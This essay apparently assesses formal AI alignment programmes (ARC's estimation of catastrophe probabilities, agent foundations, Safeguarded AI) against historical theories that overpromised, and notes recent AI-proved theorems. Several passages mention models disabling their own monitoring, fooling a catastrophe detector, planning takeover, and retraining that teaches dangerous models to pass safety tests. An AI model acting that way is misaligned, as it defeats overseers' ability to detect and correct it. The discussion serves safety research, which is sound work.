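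Sometimes the probability of disaster can be calculated without any trials. For example, if a single unit of a network computes 3x + 4y, where x and y are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its output has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If an output above 23.8 leads to disaster, the probability of disaster is about one in a million, because 23.8 is 4.76 standard deviations above the mean.

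*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an algorithm for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of network in which each layer feeds the next. The values in later layers no longer follow a simple bell curve, so the algorithm uses the mean, the spread and finer details of the distribution at one layer to calculate them for the next. For most networks with random weights, it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling needs. ARC conjectures that some such method can at least match sampling for random networks of every design, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

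Winer calls these methods "mechanistic", and admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Winer's example is the share of whole numbers up to about a billion that have an even number of prime factors. If a researcher checks 1,000 at random and finds that 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that odd and even should be equally common, and adjusts only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives 50.000002 per cent. The true share is very close to half, so the mechanistic estimate is far closer.

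It does better because the starting argument is good. In a trained network, a similar argument could fail badly. If training had made y a disguised copy of x, the unit above would compute 7x, with a standard deviation of 7. Disaster would then be only 3.4 standard deviations away and would happen about once in 3,000 times, more than 300 times as often as estimated. ARC hopes that every such surprise has a reason, and that researchers can find that reason in the network's structure and feed it back into the estimate.

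### What ARC still lacks

The finished method would detect structure as training creates it, use that structure to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of using structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find good simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

ARC plans to watch training as well as inspect the finished network, because most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a trained model's weights were that hard to analyse, the only chance to understand its workings would be to watch them form during training.

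Another gap is how to handle real data. The result for random networks assumes inputs drawn from a known bell curve, but nobody can deduce the proportions in which people ask a chatbot about homework, divorce and other subjects. ARC is willing to learn these proportions from samples because training may have shaped the model, but not the world, to fool its overseers. Winer thinks this problem has recently become a set of definite technical questions, which ARC has spent little time on.

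ARC also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour to use as the model's target. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. A reader of Christiano's announcement raised the same problem, arguing that no fact inside a network determines what its users meant or which outcomes they would accept. Better estimates don't solve this problem, but they might help with narrower questions where people largely agree on what counts as failure, such as how often a model will disable its own monitoring.

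Training a model against the estimate carries a further risk, because the estimate is a proxy. If the method overlooks one kind of failure, training may remove the failures it detects and leave, or even encourage, the ones it misses. ARC knows this and wants an estimator that works even against a model optimised to defeat it. The result for random networks does not show that such an estimator exists, because random networks are not optimised to defeat one.

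### Ten per cent

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that current methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He sees ARC's work as a backup for that case and describes it as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds.

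He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. These numbers are personal judgments, but he defines success. The methods must find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, and they must work on models trained with real-world data. They must also answer questions that sampling cannot answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

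In the comments on the post, a reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano answered that it should let researchers predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than it takes to play the games. The predicted chance of winning would drop in positions where the program doesn't try, though researchers would never read that it "isn't trying". Similarly, if a model were planning a takeover, they would see a sudden rise in the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, rather than a description of the plan.

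Christiano sees a significant chance that, if the agenda is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. In the same discussion, Christiano says that explaining those in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models, would be a huge step, which gives outsiders a milestone to watch.

One reader replied that they had already done this with their own tool, and reported an accuracy of 0.953019 for an AlgZoo network with 432 parameters. They said they had calculated the figure from the weights, and it matched the result of random sampling to all six decimal places. A million random trials would typically miss the true accuracy by about 0.0002, so an exact match suggests that the tool had counted the same trials again instead of calculating the accuracy from the weights. Christiano's standard is harder to meet by accident,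 because it requires an explanation to predict behaviour with less computation than sampling. He adds that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

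## Warning signs of overpromising, tested against the record

ARC has named a standard by which it would give up a method. Hardly anyone who promoted cybernetics, systems analysis or Cold War game theory did that. This omission is a useful warning sign for later theories only if people can see it before they know how a theory turns out, and only if it is more common among failed theories than successful ones. A history of failures alone can't establish the second condition, because it includes no successes for comparison.

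### Seven signs

An observer at the time could have checked for each sign by reading what a theory's promoters wrote or asking them a question.

1. Promoters carry the theory into new fields by sharing its vocabulary, without testing it there. Cyberneticians found feedback in brains, companies and governments but tested little of this outside engineering.
2. People disagree about a quantity the theory needs, such as a utility, criterion, payoff or specification, and the theory's users take it as given. RAND's analysts ranked bombers without an agreed measure of a good air force.
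3. Somebody applies a theorem where its assumptions fail or nobody has checked them. Conant and Ashby proved a result about regulators with perfect information and concluded that the brain must model its environment.
4. A measurable proxy replaces the aim. American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead to find out whether they were winning.
5. Nobody has said what result would count against the programme. Strategists offered models of nuclear deterrence as a benchmark but had no nuclear war to compare them with.
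6. A sponsor with a deadline rewards wide application more than good performance. President Johnson's White House imposed programme budgeting on the civilian agencies all at once.
7. Insiders publish warnings, and the people extending the theory carry on regardless. Alchian and Kessel warned that systems analyses might do more harm than good seven years before the Pentagon built its budget on them.

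This section tests the warning signs against three general claims that failed: that cybernetics is one science of animals, machines and societies, that systems analysis can budget for a whole government, and that game theory can guide strategy in a cold war. Most of the signs fit all three, with a few exceptions. Systems analysis had no central theorem to misread, and game theorists usually assumed the payoffs without measuring a proxy for them. Game theorists also listened to their own sceptics fairly soon, since military applications had become rare by 1964.

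### Four theories that worked

The comparison cases are Turing's analysis of computation, Shannon's coding theory, engineering control theory and the verified kernel seL4. A sign counts as present if either the theory's founders or its admirers showed it, because an observer at the time couldn't have known whose claims would last.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked what a clerk can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. The clerk sees only a few symbols at once, has a limited number of states of mind, and at each step writes a symbol or looks at a nearby square of the paper. A simple machine with a paper tape can copy each of these steps, so Turing concluded that it can calculate anything the clerk can.

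He then proved that no such machine can solve certain problems. A later version of his argument supposes that there is a checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The checker is wrong about this program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

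Turing had no sponsor with a deadline. His definition of a mechanical method was open to dispute, but he argued for it instead of assuming it. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same set of calculable functions by a very different route. Anyone could refute the definition by finding a procedure that a clerk can follow and no machine can, and in 90 years nobody has.

Even so, two of the signs are easy to find. People have called brains, cells and even the universe computers, often without proposing any new test. They also misuse the theorem, for example by inferring that nobody can verify any program, when it rules out only a method that works for every program.

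Altair's essay *Agent foundations* offers Turing as a precedent for theorists who run no experiments. It describes him as having considerable experience of computers and wanting to help people build better ones. But the title of his 1936 paper names a problem in logic, and "computer" then usually meant a person. The precedent is also weaker than it looks because anyone could compare Turing's description of a clerk calculating with their own long division, while nobody can yet make such a comparison for a very powerful AI agent. Altair's critic adds that computation may be unique in how neatly mathematicians formalised it.

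Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a capacity. Suppose a line flips 11 per cent of the bits sent through it, at random. Its capacity, per bit sent, is

C = 1 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5

In a long transmission, 1,000 bits on this line can therefore carry nearly 500 bits of message with as few errors as anyone likes, and no code can reliably carry more. The theorem didn't provide a practical code, and engineers took until the 1990s to get close to the limit. But they could always measure how far their codes fell short of it, and a code that reliably beat the limit would have refuted the theorem.

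Shannon left the disputed quantity, meaning, out of his theory, writing that the meaning of messages was irrelevant to the engineering problem. Other people put it back in, which led to the bandwagon he complained about. Noll quotes his conclusion that the subject had "certainly been sold, if not oversold". Much of the later praise made equally broad claims for the theory. *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter of a biography, collects tributes to it, including one that calls it a "universal clue to solving problems in different fields of science".

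An observer in 1956 who judged information theory by its vocabulary, by how much people read into its theorems and by whether they heeded warnings might have dismissed one of the most useful theories of the century. Communication engineers did heed Shannon's warning. In 1958 one of them, Peter Elias, published an editorial mocking an imaginary paper called "Information Theory, Photosynthesis, and Religion". Psychologists, however, went on applying the theory for years.

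Control engineers test a theory whenever they switch on a device designed with it. In 1932 Harry Nyquist of Bell Laboratories showed how to predict from measurements whether a feedback amplifier would oscillate. An amplifier that oscillated despite a prediction of stability would have proved him wrong. Military sponsors wanted the theory to apply widely, and later paid engineers to extend it to guns, aircraft and missiles, often in a hurry. Failures such as a missile missing its target were still hard to overlook.

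Control theory also uses proxies. From the 1960s, engineers designed many controllers to minimise the total over time of

error² + r × effort²

where r is how much they mind using fuel or wearing out the motors. Nobody wants a small sum of squares for its own sake. Engineers choose a value of r, look at how the aircraft responds, and change r if the ride is too rough. Wiener had done something similar when he minimised squared distances but counted hits.

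A linear-quadratic controller that measures every relevant variable directly stays stable even if its corrections are only a little more than half as strong as intended, or many times stronger. Many engineers assumed that a similar guarantee held when the controller had to estimate some variables from noisy measurements. John Doyle's 1978 paper "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators" gave a counterexample. Its full abstract is "There are none." Engineers responded by developing robust control, which accounts for errors in the model from the start of the design.

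Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the seL4 kernel, published the assumptions behind its own proof. It reports that it verified 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on one family of processors and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. It also assumes that any devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.

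The most striking entry concerns the proof that the kernel doesn't leak secrets. The proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can escape, and the developers write that they "know this not to be the case". The model leaves out timing, so a program might learn a secret from how long an operation takes. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which used timing to read secrets from ordinary processors. A user who had read the list would have known that the proof did not cover this kind of leak.

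seL4 still shows two of the signs. The American military programme that put verified software on a helicopter had a deadline and wanted the method to spread. And in 2016 *Quanta Magazine* reported on that programme under the headline "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed", which goes well beyond what anyone had proved. The developers themselves warn that with mathematical proof "it is easy to get carried away".

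### What the counts are worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much more often failed theories show a sign than successful ones do. With only seven cases, raw counts can produce an absurd ratio, such as infinity when no successful theory shows the sign. Add-one smoothing prevents this by adding two imaginary cases to each group, one with the sign and one without.

Sharing vocabulary without tests appears in all 3 failures and 2 of the 4 successes. After smoothing, the rates are (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 and (2 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the ratio is 1.6. Someone who started with even odds that a theory would fail should move to odds of 1.6 to 1 after seeing this sign, a probability of 1.6/2.6, or about 62 per cent.

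| Sign | Failures showing it | Successes showing it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary without tests | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 (Turing, Shannon) | 1.6 | 62% |
| Disputed quantity taken as given | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 4.8 | 83% |
| Theorem read beyond its assumptions | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0.72 | 42% |
| Proxy in place of the aim | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 (control theory) | 1.8 | 64% |
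| No result would count against it | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 4.8 | 83% |
| Sponsors with deadlines reward breadth | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 (control theory, seL4) | 1.6 | 62% |
| Insiders' warnings unheeded | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 (Shannon) | 1.8 | 64% |

The move from 50 to 62 per cent is small and may be luck. If five of the seven cases showed a sign for reasons unrelated to failure, there would still be a two-in-seven chance that those five included all three failures.

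The numbers also depend on judgments that reasonable people could make differently. Cybernetics took much of its vocabulary from control engineering, and in the 1970s some economists tried to steer whole economies by optimal control. Counting these episodes against control theory gives 3 successes out of 4 for shared vocabulary, a ratio of 1.2 and a probability of 55 per cent. Game theory's record in auctions and biology could justify moving it to the other group, and a disputed quantity would then raise the chance of failure to 72 per cent instead of 83.

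A worse problem is that the cases and the signs were both chosen in hindsight. The three movements are on the list because they famously disappointed people, and the four successes because they famously worked. The signs come from reading about the failures, and nobody has counted the forgotten theories that showed none of these signs and failed anyway. A sign that appears in exactly three of the seven cases has only a 1 in 35 chance of matching the three failures by luck, but someone who chooses the signs after seeing the cases can always find a few that match.

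We also can't multiply the ratios together, because the signs overlap too much. For example, if promoters never say what would count against a programme, an insider who doubts it has no agreed result to point to, and the others can ignore the warning more easily. Multiplying the ratios would raise the probability for a theory with all seven signs from 50 to over 99 per cent, on the evidence of seven cases.

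With those reservations, two signs separate the programmes that overpromised from the clear successes: users take a disputed quantity as given, and nobody can say what result would count against the programme. Control engineers and the makers of seL4 also take their goals as given, but hardly anyone disputes goals such as keeping an amplifier from howling. The second sign is partly circular, because people can't recognise a theory as a clear success unless it could have failed some test.

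A misread theorem is a sign of ambition, or perhaps just of fame. People misread theorems from all four successes, and a theory needs a theorem before anyone can misread it. Control theory stood out because Doyle could publish a counterexample and other engineers acted on it. Shared vocabulary and eager sponsors are also mostly signs of ambition. Proxies and unheeded warnings fall in between, and judging a single case differently would change either ratio substantially.

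### The signs in three current programmes

| Sign | Agent foundations | Safeguarded AI | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary without tests | Yes. "Agent" can cover people, companies and AI models, with few tests on any of them | Partly. One mathematical language is meant to serve nearly 40 kinds of application, but cybersecurity comes first | Partly. The main conjecture covers every kind of network, but ARC tests one kind at a time |
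| Disputed quantity taken as given | Partly. Many results assume a utility function, though some researchers study agents without one | Partly. Proofs need a specification from outside, but the programme funds research on how people could agree on one | Yes, for now. ARC has put off defining good behaviour |
| Theorem read beyond its assumptions | Yes, in the coherence argument, though critics soon identified the missing assumption | A risk whenever people hear "guarantee" and forget the world model | Not so far. ARC treats its result on random networks as a first step |
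| Proxy in place of the aim | No. Researchers measure very little | Possibly, in scientific modelling, where consistency may stand in for correctness | Yes, by design. ARC would train models against an estimate of catastrophe |
| No result would count against it | Largely yes | Partly. Attackers are to test the software, but the largest benefits are expected after the programme ends | Yes for the claim that explanations exist, no for the claim that they are cheap to find |
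| Sponsors with deadlines reward breadth | No. Money is scarce | Yes. The programme ends in 2027, and its sponsor wants very large returns | No clear sign |
| Insiders' warnings unheeded | No. Researchers and critics argue in public | No. The directors have changed the plan twice | No. Staff publish the gaps themselves |
| Best reply | The agents that matter don't exist yet, and the mathematics can be tried on ordinary physical systems | A language that runs on a computer shows its limits, and the directors have already cancelled plans that events overtook | Anyone can check whether its estimates beat random sampling |

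The disputed quantity is a problem for all three programmes because people disagree about what AI should do. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* contrasts a sensor, which an engineer can require to report a measurement every so many milliseconds within a stated error, with an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have written a specification for that AI's work in 1994, because nobody had yet thought of the cloud computing business that Amazon later invented. One reader replied that engineers can specify the outcomes to avoid without specifying everything else. That helps with a power grid, where engineers can specify a range of voltages, but "don't break the law" is much less precise.

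This weakens the sign as evidence against any one programme. A company that aligns its models by trial and error, with no formal theory, also has to decide what good behaviour is. In the historical cases, too, the sign may have indicated hard problems more than bad theories. It is still fair to ask what each programme does about the gap.

Safeguarded AI does the most to address this. Ammann wants methods that let the people affected by a specification deliberate over acceptable risks, and ways of combining their preferences when they disagree. This is an old problem with no agreed solution, but the programme at least treats it as part of the work. Ammann also suggests that for models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. That would catch some mistakes, but a consistent model of an economy can be completely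 wrong, and even World3's equations were consistent enough to run on a computer.

ARC's plan in *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a "catastrophe detector" that sorts a model's outputs into catastrophic and harmless ones. Developers could build it from several AI models that investigate whether another is acting suspiciously. ARC admits that a cleverer model might fool the detector. It is therefore a proxy for whatever people mean by catastrophe, and estimating more accurately how often it goes off doesn't improve its ability to recognize catastrophes.

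### Tests, odds and changes of course

ARC has improved most at stating what would count against its approach. It admits in the same article that it used to have no particular benchmark for judging its progress, but it now uses random sampling. If a tester runs a network on 10,000 random inputs to estimate the probability of something that happens half the time, the typical error is √(0.25/10,000), or 0.005. ARC's method must do at least as well in the same computing time, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

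The first version of this standard had a loophole. The method receives an explanation of the network as an aid, and that explanation could have contained the answer. ARC noticed this and now requires good answers to many randomly chosen questions, because a short explanation couldn't list all those answers in advance. ARC also opened the problem to outsiders. jamesrahenry's *Predicting a network without running* describes a public contest with more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimates.

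So far ARC has met its standard in easy cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result on random networks to part of the "base case" in a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that a statement holds at the start and then that each step preserves it. Here the start is a network before training, and the steps are the changes made during training. ARC's comparison acknowledges how much is missing, since the base case alone proves nothing about trained networks.

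ARC believes that whenever a simple argument mispredicts a computation, a better argument would explain why. This is nearly impossible to refute, because researchers who search for years without finding that argument can always say it exists. Christiano's riskier bet, that finding explanations takes little more compute than training the network, is easier to refute because anyone can compare the two amounts.

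Christiano also deserves credit for giving odds, but ARC's failure would be only weak evidence against them. *Returning to ARC* gives ARC a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. Suppose a sceptic gives it 1 per cent, and ARC fails. Christiano gave this outcome a probability of 0.90 and the sceptic gave it 0.99, so the failure favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. Christiano's forecast that ARC has a significant chance of recognising a failing agenda within 6 to 12 months is more useful, because people then know when to ask what ARC has learned.

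Agent foundations has the weakest record on this sign. Altair sees no need for experiments in his own work, but other researchers in the field want some kind of feedback. *The Plan* (2024), an update on natural abstraction, describes a turn towards building a product whose users' reactions would show how well the theory works. *The Plan* (2025) proposes to learn about abstraction by applying the mathematics to many ordinary physical systems. Either would be a real test if the researchers said beforehand which results would make them drop the theory.

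Researchers can partly test a theory of alignment without a superintelligent agent. The essay on high-reliability engineering describes a team that built part of a spacecraft meant to fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The team couldn't rehearse there, but it could test the parts for heat, vibration and radiation, and compare many measurements with its predictions. The device worked the first time. Partial tests can justify a good deal of trust if they produce measurements that a wrong theory would fail to predict.

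Safeguarded AI has set itself some tests of this kind. In 2026 it invited teams to apply to build and verify software for security-critical systems, and other teams to apply to attack that software. But Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends, so disappointing results in 2027 needn't count as failure. The possible applications range from cryptographic libraries to vaccine supply chains and hospital triage, and success with a firewall would be little evidence that the approach works for triage. ARIA encourages such broad ambitions by looking for programmes that could bring "massive social and economic returns".

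Sponsors have not pushed agent foundations to be broad. According to comments beneath *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), several former members of MIRI's team applied for funding together and received relatively little. The field's breadth probably comes from the researchers' own interest in very general questions.

All three programmes have published changes of course, which is more than most of their predecessors did. Ammann's team writes that progress in AI falsified its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The team cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. In an earlier interview announcing the end of the machine-learning work, ARIA had described its conviction in the programme's vision as "unchanged" (ARIA, 2025). That may be reasonable, because the cancelled work was only a means to the vision, but it leaves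 open what would change ARIA's conviction.

MIRI went further by including a dissent in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). The update made policy and communications the priority, but one insider argues in it that research is still the institute's greater strength and calls for more empirical work. It also gives researchers' forecasts from late 2023 of how long AI would take to reach human level. The median was nine years, and one outlier was 52. Hitch and his colleagues had also published their doubts, but the Pentagon didn't attach them to the order that created its new budget.

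ARC's researchers are just as open about gaps. They have long hoped to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but ARC's Winer writes that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture. ARC has mostly set it aside for now. None of these changes came from a theorem or experiment that went against a programme's central idea, so nobody knows yet how the people running a programme would respond to such a result.

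## Does the history count against a formal theory of alignment?

A sceptic could ignore the details of today's programmes and argue from history alone:

1. Cybernetics, systems analysis, Cold War game theory and formal theories of alignment are all attempts at a general mathematical theory of systems with purposes.
2. The three older attempts failed as general theories.
3. They failed because systems with purposes resist formalisation, and not because of politics, a lack of money or weak computers.
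4. The same obstacle exists for AI.

The conclusion is that a formal theory of alignment should fail too. The argument needs all four premises, so it is weaker than it sounds. If each premise independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If one of them is false, a theory of alignment might still fail, but this argument would no longer be a reason to expect it.

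### Do these theories belong together?

Add-one smoothing can also turn a record into a forecast. Three failures out of three give the next theory a (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) chance of failing. Adding theories that worked changes the forecast a good deal:

| Theories in the class | Failures | Chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
| The three movements | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| The same, plus engineering control theory | 3 of 4 | 67% |
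| The same, plus Turing, Shannon and seL4 | 3 of 7 | 44% |

Turing and Shannon weren't studying systems with purposes, so the sceptic can reasonably leave them out. Control theory is harder to exclude, because it is the study of steering systems towards a goal.

The right row also depends on the programme. Agent foundations belongs with cybernetics, since its researchers want concepts that apply to any agent. Safeguarded AI may build a verified firewall, which would be much more like seL4. ARC is closer to Turing because it studies computations, whether or not they have goals. Even agent foundations might not stay with cybernetics. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, asks whether agency is a good abstraction at all, and whether researchers move too easily between theories of superintelligence and today's language models. If researchers drop the concept of an agent, the record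 of earlier theories of goal-directed systems will be less relevant to whatever replaces it.

The claim that all three movements failed as general theories also needs qualifying. Game theorists took the same idea of equilibrium from economics to biology, and it worked wherever somebody could write the rules or measure the payoffs. That requirement limited the theory, but not to a single field. A theory of alignment could also be less general than any of the three, because it has to cover only the AI systems that people build.

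### Newton, Darwin and the theories nobody remembers

In 2026 a critic told Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin and mathematical reasoning before Turing. Hardly anyone can imagine an elegant theory until somebody finds it, so a subject that is not yet understood looks much like one that is too complicated for such a theory. Ngo accepted that not every field has had such a breakthrough.

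The obvious objection is that people remember the successes. Suppose that 100 subjects look hopelessly messy, and ten turn out to have an elegant theory. Historians write about all ten successes but only two of the 90 failures. A reader of those histories would see ten successes in 12 cases, or 83 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. In the 1940s, for example, the American psychologist Clark Hull tried and failed to derive the behaviour of mammals from a set of numbered postulates. He was among the most cited psychologists of his time, but few people outside psychology have heard of him.

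The sceptic has the same problem in reverse, having picked three movements that are famous for disappointing people. We can't tell from either list how often messy subjects turn out to have simple theories, and nobody seems to know. So Ngo's reply refutes the argument that a theory of intelligence can't exist because intelligence looks messy, but it gives no reason to expect such a theory soon.

Ngo's examples also differ in what people can do with them. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to predict where a particular planet will be next year. Darwin's theory explains why animals have eyes, but biologists can't use it to predict which species will live on an island in a million years. Turing's theory shows what computers can't do, but not whether a given program is safe. Even if agency has an elegant theory, it may be more like Darwin's than Newton's, and someone deciding whether to switch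 on a particular AI system needs a theory that helps predict what that system will do.

### What went wrong with the movements

One way to separate an intrinsic cause from bad luck is to look for places where the luck was better.

| Movement | Bad luck | Where the luck was better |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | An American laboratory lost its funding, and a coup ended Cybersyn | The Soviet Union paid for large institutes, which produced no unified science of control |
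| Systems analysis | Civilian agencies had too few analysts and too little preparation | The Pentagon had skilled analysts and still couldn't calculate how much to spend on defence |
| Cold War game theory | Computers of the 1950s couldn't solve realistic battles | Modern computers solve far larger games, but can't supply the payoffs for a nuclear war |

The evidence for an intrinsic cause of failure is strongest for systems analysis, because the same Pentagon office succeeded with narrower decisions. For game theory, part of the evidence is the folk theorem. A faster computer can list more equilibria, but it can't show which one the players will choose.

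The history of cybernetics is weak evidence against a formal theory of alignment, because neither OGAS nor Cybersyn was fairly tested and Soviet institutes had political problems that funding didn't solve. Shalizi's point that different kinds of control have little in common is a better reason for doubt than the outcome of any project.

So something intrinsic probably did go wrong, at least for systems analysis and game theory. Purpose itself can't have been the cause, because mathematicians describe autopilots, bidders in auctions and fighting animals well, and all of these have goals in some sense. The trouble came from three more specific conditions. People disagreed about the aim, as they did over the federal budget. Circumstances changed before anyone could collect enough data, which was Wiener's reason for staying out of social science. And people changed their behaviour when somebody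 measured it, as officers did when they inflated the count of enemy dead. Whether the history applies to AI depends on which of these conditions AI shares.

### What is different about an AI system

AI differs most from a society in how much data researchers can collect. An economist can't rerun the 1970s with a different interest rate, but a company can copy a network, run it a million times on inputs it chooses, change a single weight, see what happens, then change it back. It can also read every weight, whereas Wiener couldn't look inside an enemy pilot. ARC's difficulties with even tiny networks show that reading the weights isn't the same as understanding them, but more research might make them understandable. Developers can also redesign an AI system to suit a theory, which planners could hardly do with a country.

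Measurement, however, may be a worse problem for AI than it was for generals. Suppose a company trains 100 models, ten of which are dangerous, and has a test that passes every safe model and catches nine of the dangerous ones. If the company discards those nine, only one of the remaining 91 models is dangerous, or about 1 per cent. If it instead retrains the nine until they pass, the retraining might make five of them safe and teach the other four to pass while staying dangerous. Then five of the 100 models are dangerous, and all five have passed the test. This can happen without the four models intending to deceive anyone, because retraining rewards any change that makes them pass.

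Disagreement about the aim is at least as bad as before. Voters who disliked a housing project could at least see what had been built, but Conitzer says people may not understand a very capable system's decisions well enough to give useful feedback. He compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have a view on whether to eat or go to the park first, but not on which country to choose.

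The worst failures of AI may also allow no second try. Engineers improved bridges partly by studying the ones that fell. Suppose instead that each new generation of AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster from which nobody can recover. The chance of at least one in 20 generations is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

People who got through all 20 generations safely would have no failure to study. They also couldn't conclude from their record that the risk was small, because a risk of 13 per cent per generation would still produce such a record about 6 per cent of the time.

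The historical argument is therefore strongest against a theory meant to settle what an AI should do in every situation, because such a theory would repeat the attempt to budget for a whole government. It gives much less reason to doubt theorems about how a network computes or what a piece of software can't do.

### Machines that prove theorems

Ashby, Hitch and von Neumann had to prove their theorems by hand, but that has changed very quickly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

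Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measures the change by ranking open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers. In the last six months, mathematicians and AI systems have resolved 32 of the top 100, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The speed-up extends well beyond the most famous problems:

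| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

According to Binder, explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the problems people resolved over the past decade, so the AI results aren't mostly lucky counterexamples either.

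Alignment researchers have begun to use these abilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution, an AI safety start-up, translated a famous theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that mathematicians can smooth out the sharp points and crossings of a large class of shapes. The theorem matters for singular learning theory, which relates how well a network performs on new data to the shape of the set of weights that give low error. A Resolution researcher worked out a 112-page plan with AI agents, then had other agents carry it out. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The company says it has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

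This removes one obstacle that the older movements happened to face, a shortage of people who could do the mathematics. How much it helps depends on what else a theory of alignment needs. If proving the theorems would take ten years, and finding and testing the right definitions another ten, making the proofs 50 times faster would reduce the total from 20 years to 10.2.

There may also be less time. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) describes a common reaction to the Riemann proof, which is that a model that can make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, and that current alignment methods will probably fail when it does. Snider agrees that very capable AI is coming soon but not that the proof makes disaster more likely. Snider thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world. This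 order of events helps only if people use the interval to work on safety, and AI companies can also use the same models to build stronger ones.

### Who chooses the definitions?

A good definition can make a theorem easy to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls that one of his best results took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. Alignment theory mostly lacks such preliminaries. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of harm, or of what it means for an AI to accept correction.

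There is some evidence that AI can invent concepts as well as prove theorems. The results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, in *Shtetl-Optimized*. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from an AI, but she said it "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built by a strange recursive construction and differs from both of the codes specialists already knew. A code here is a way of writing information so that a quick test can detect errors in it.

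Other solutions reused human ideas in surprising places. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) had listed creating concepts among the contributions for which human mathematicians should get credit, because AI tools couldn't reproduce them. Less than two months later, the claim that AI tools couldn't create concepts looked doubtful.

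But the new code could be judged by whether it led to a proof of the conjecture Subhash Khot had stated in 2002, and it did. A definition of harm has to match what people mean and care about, and no theorem shows whether it does.

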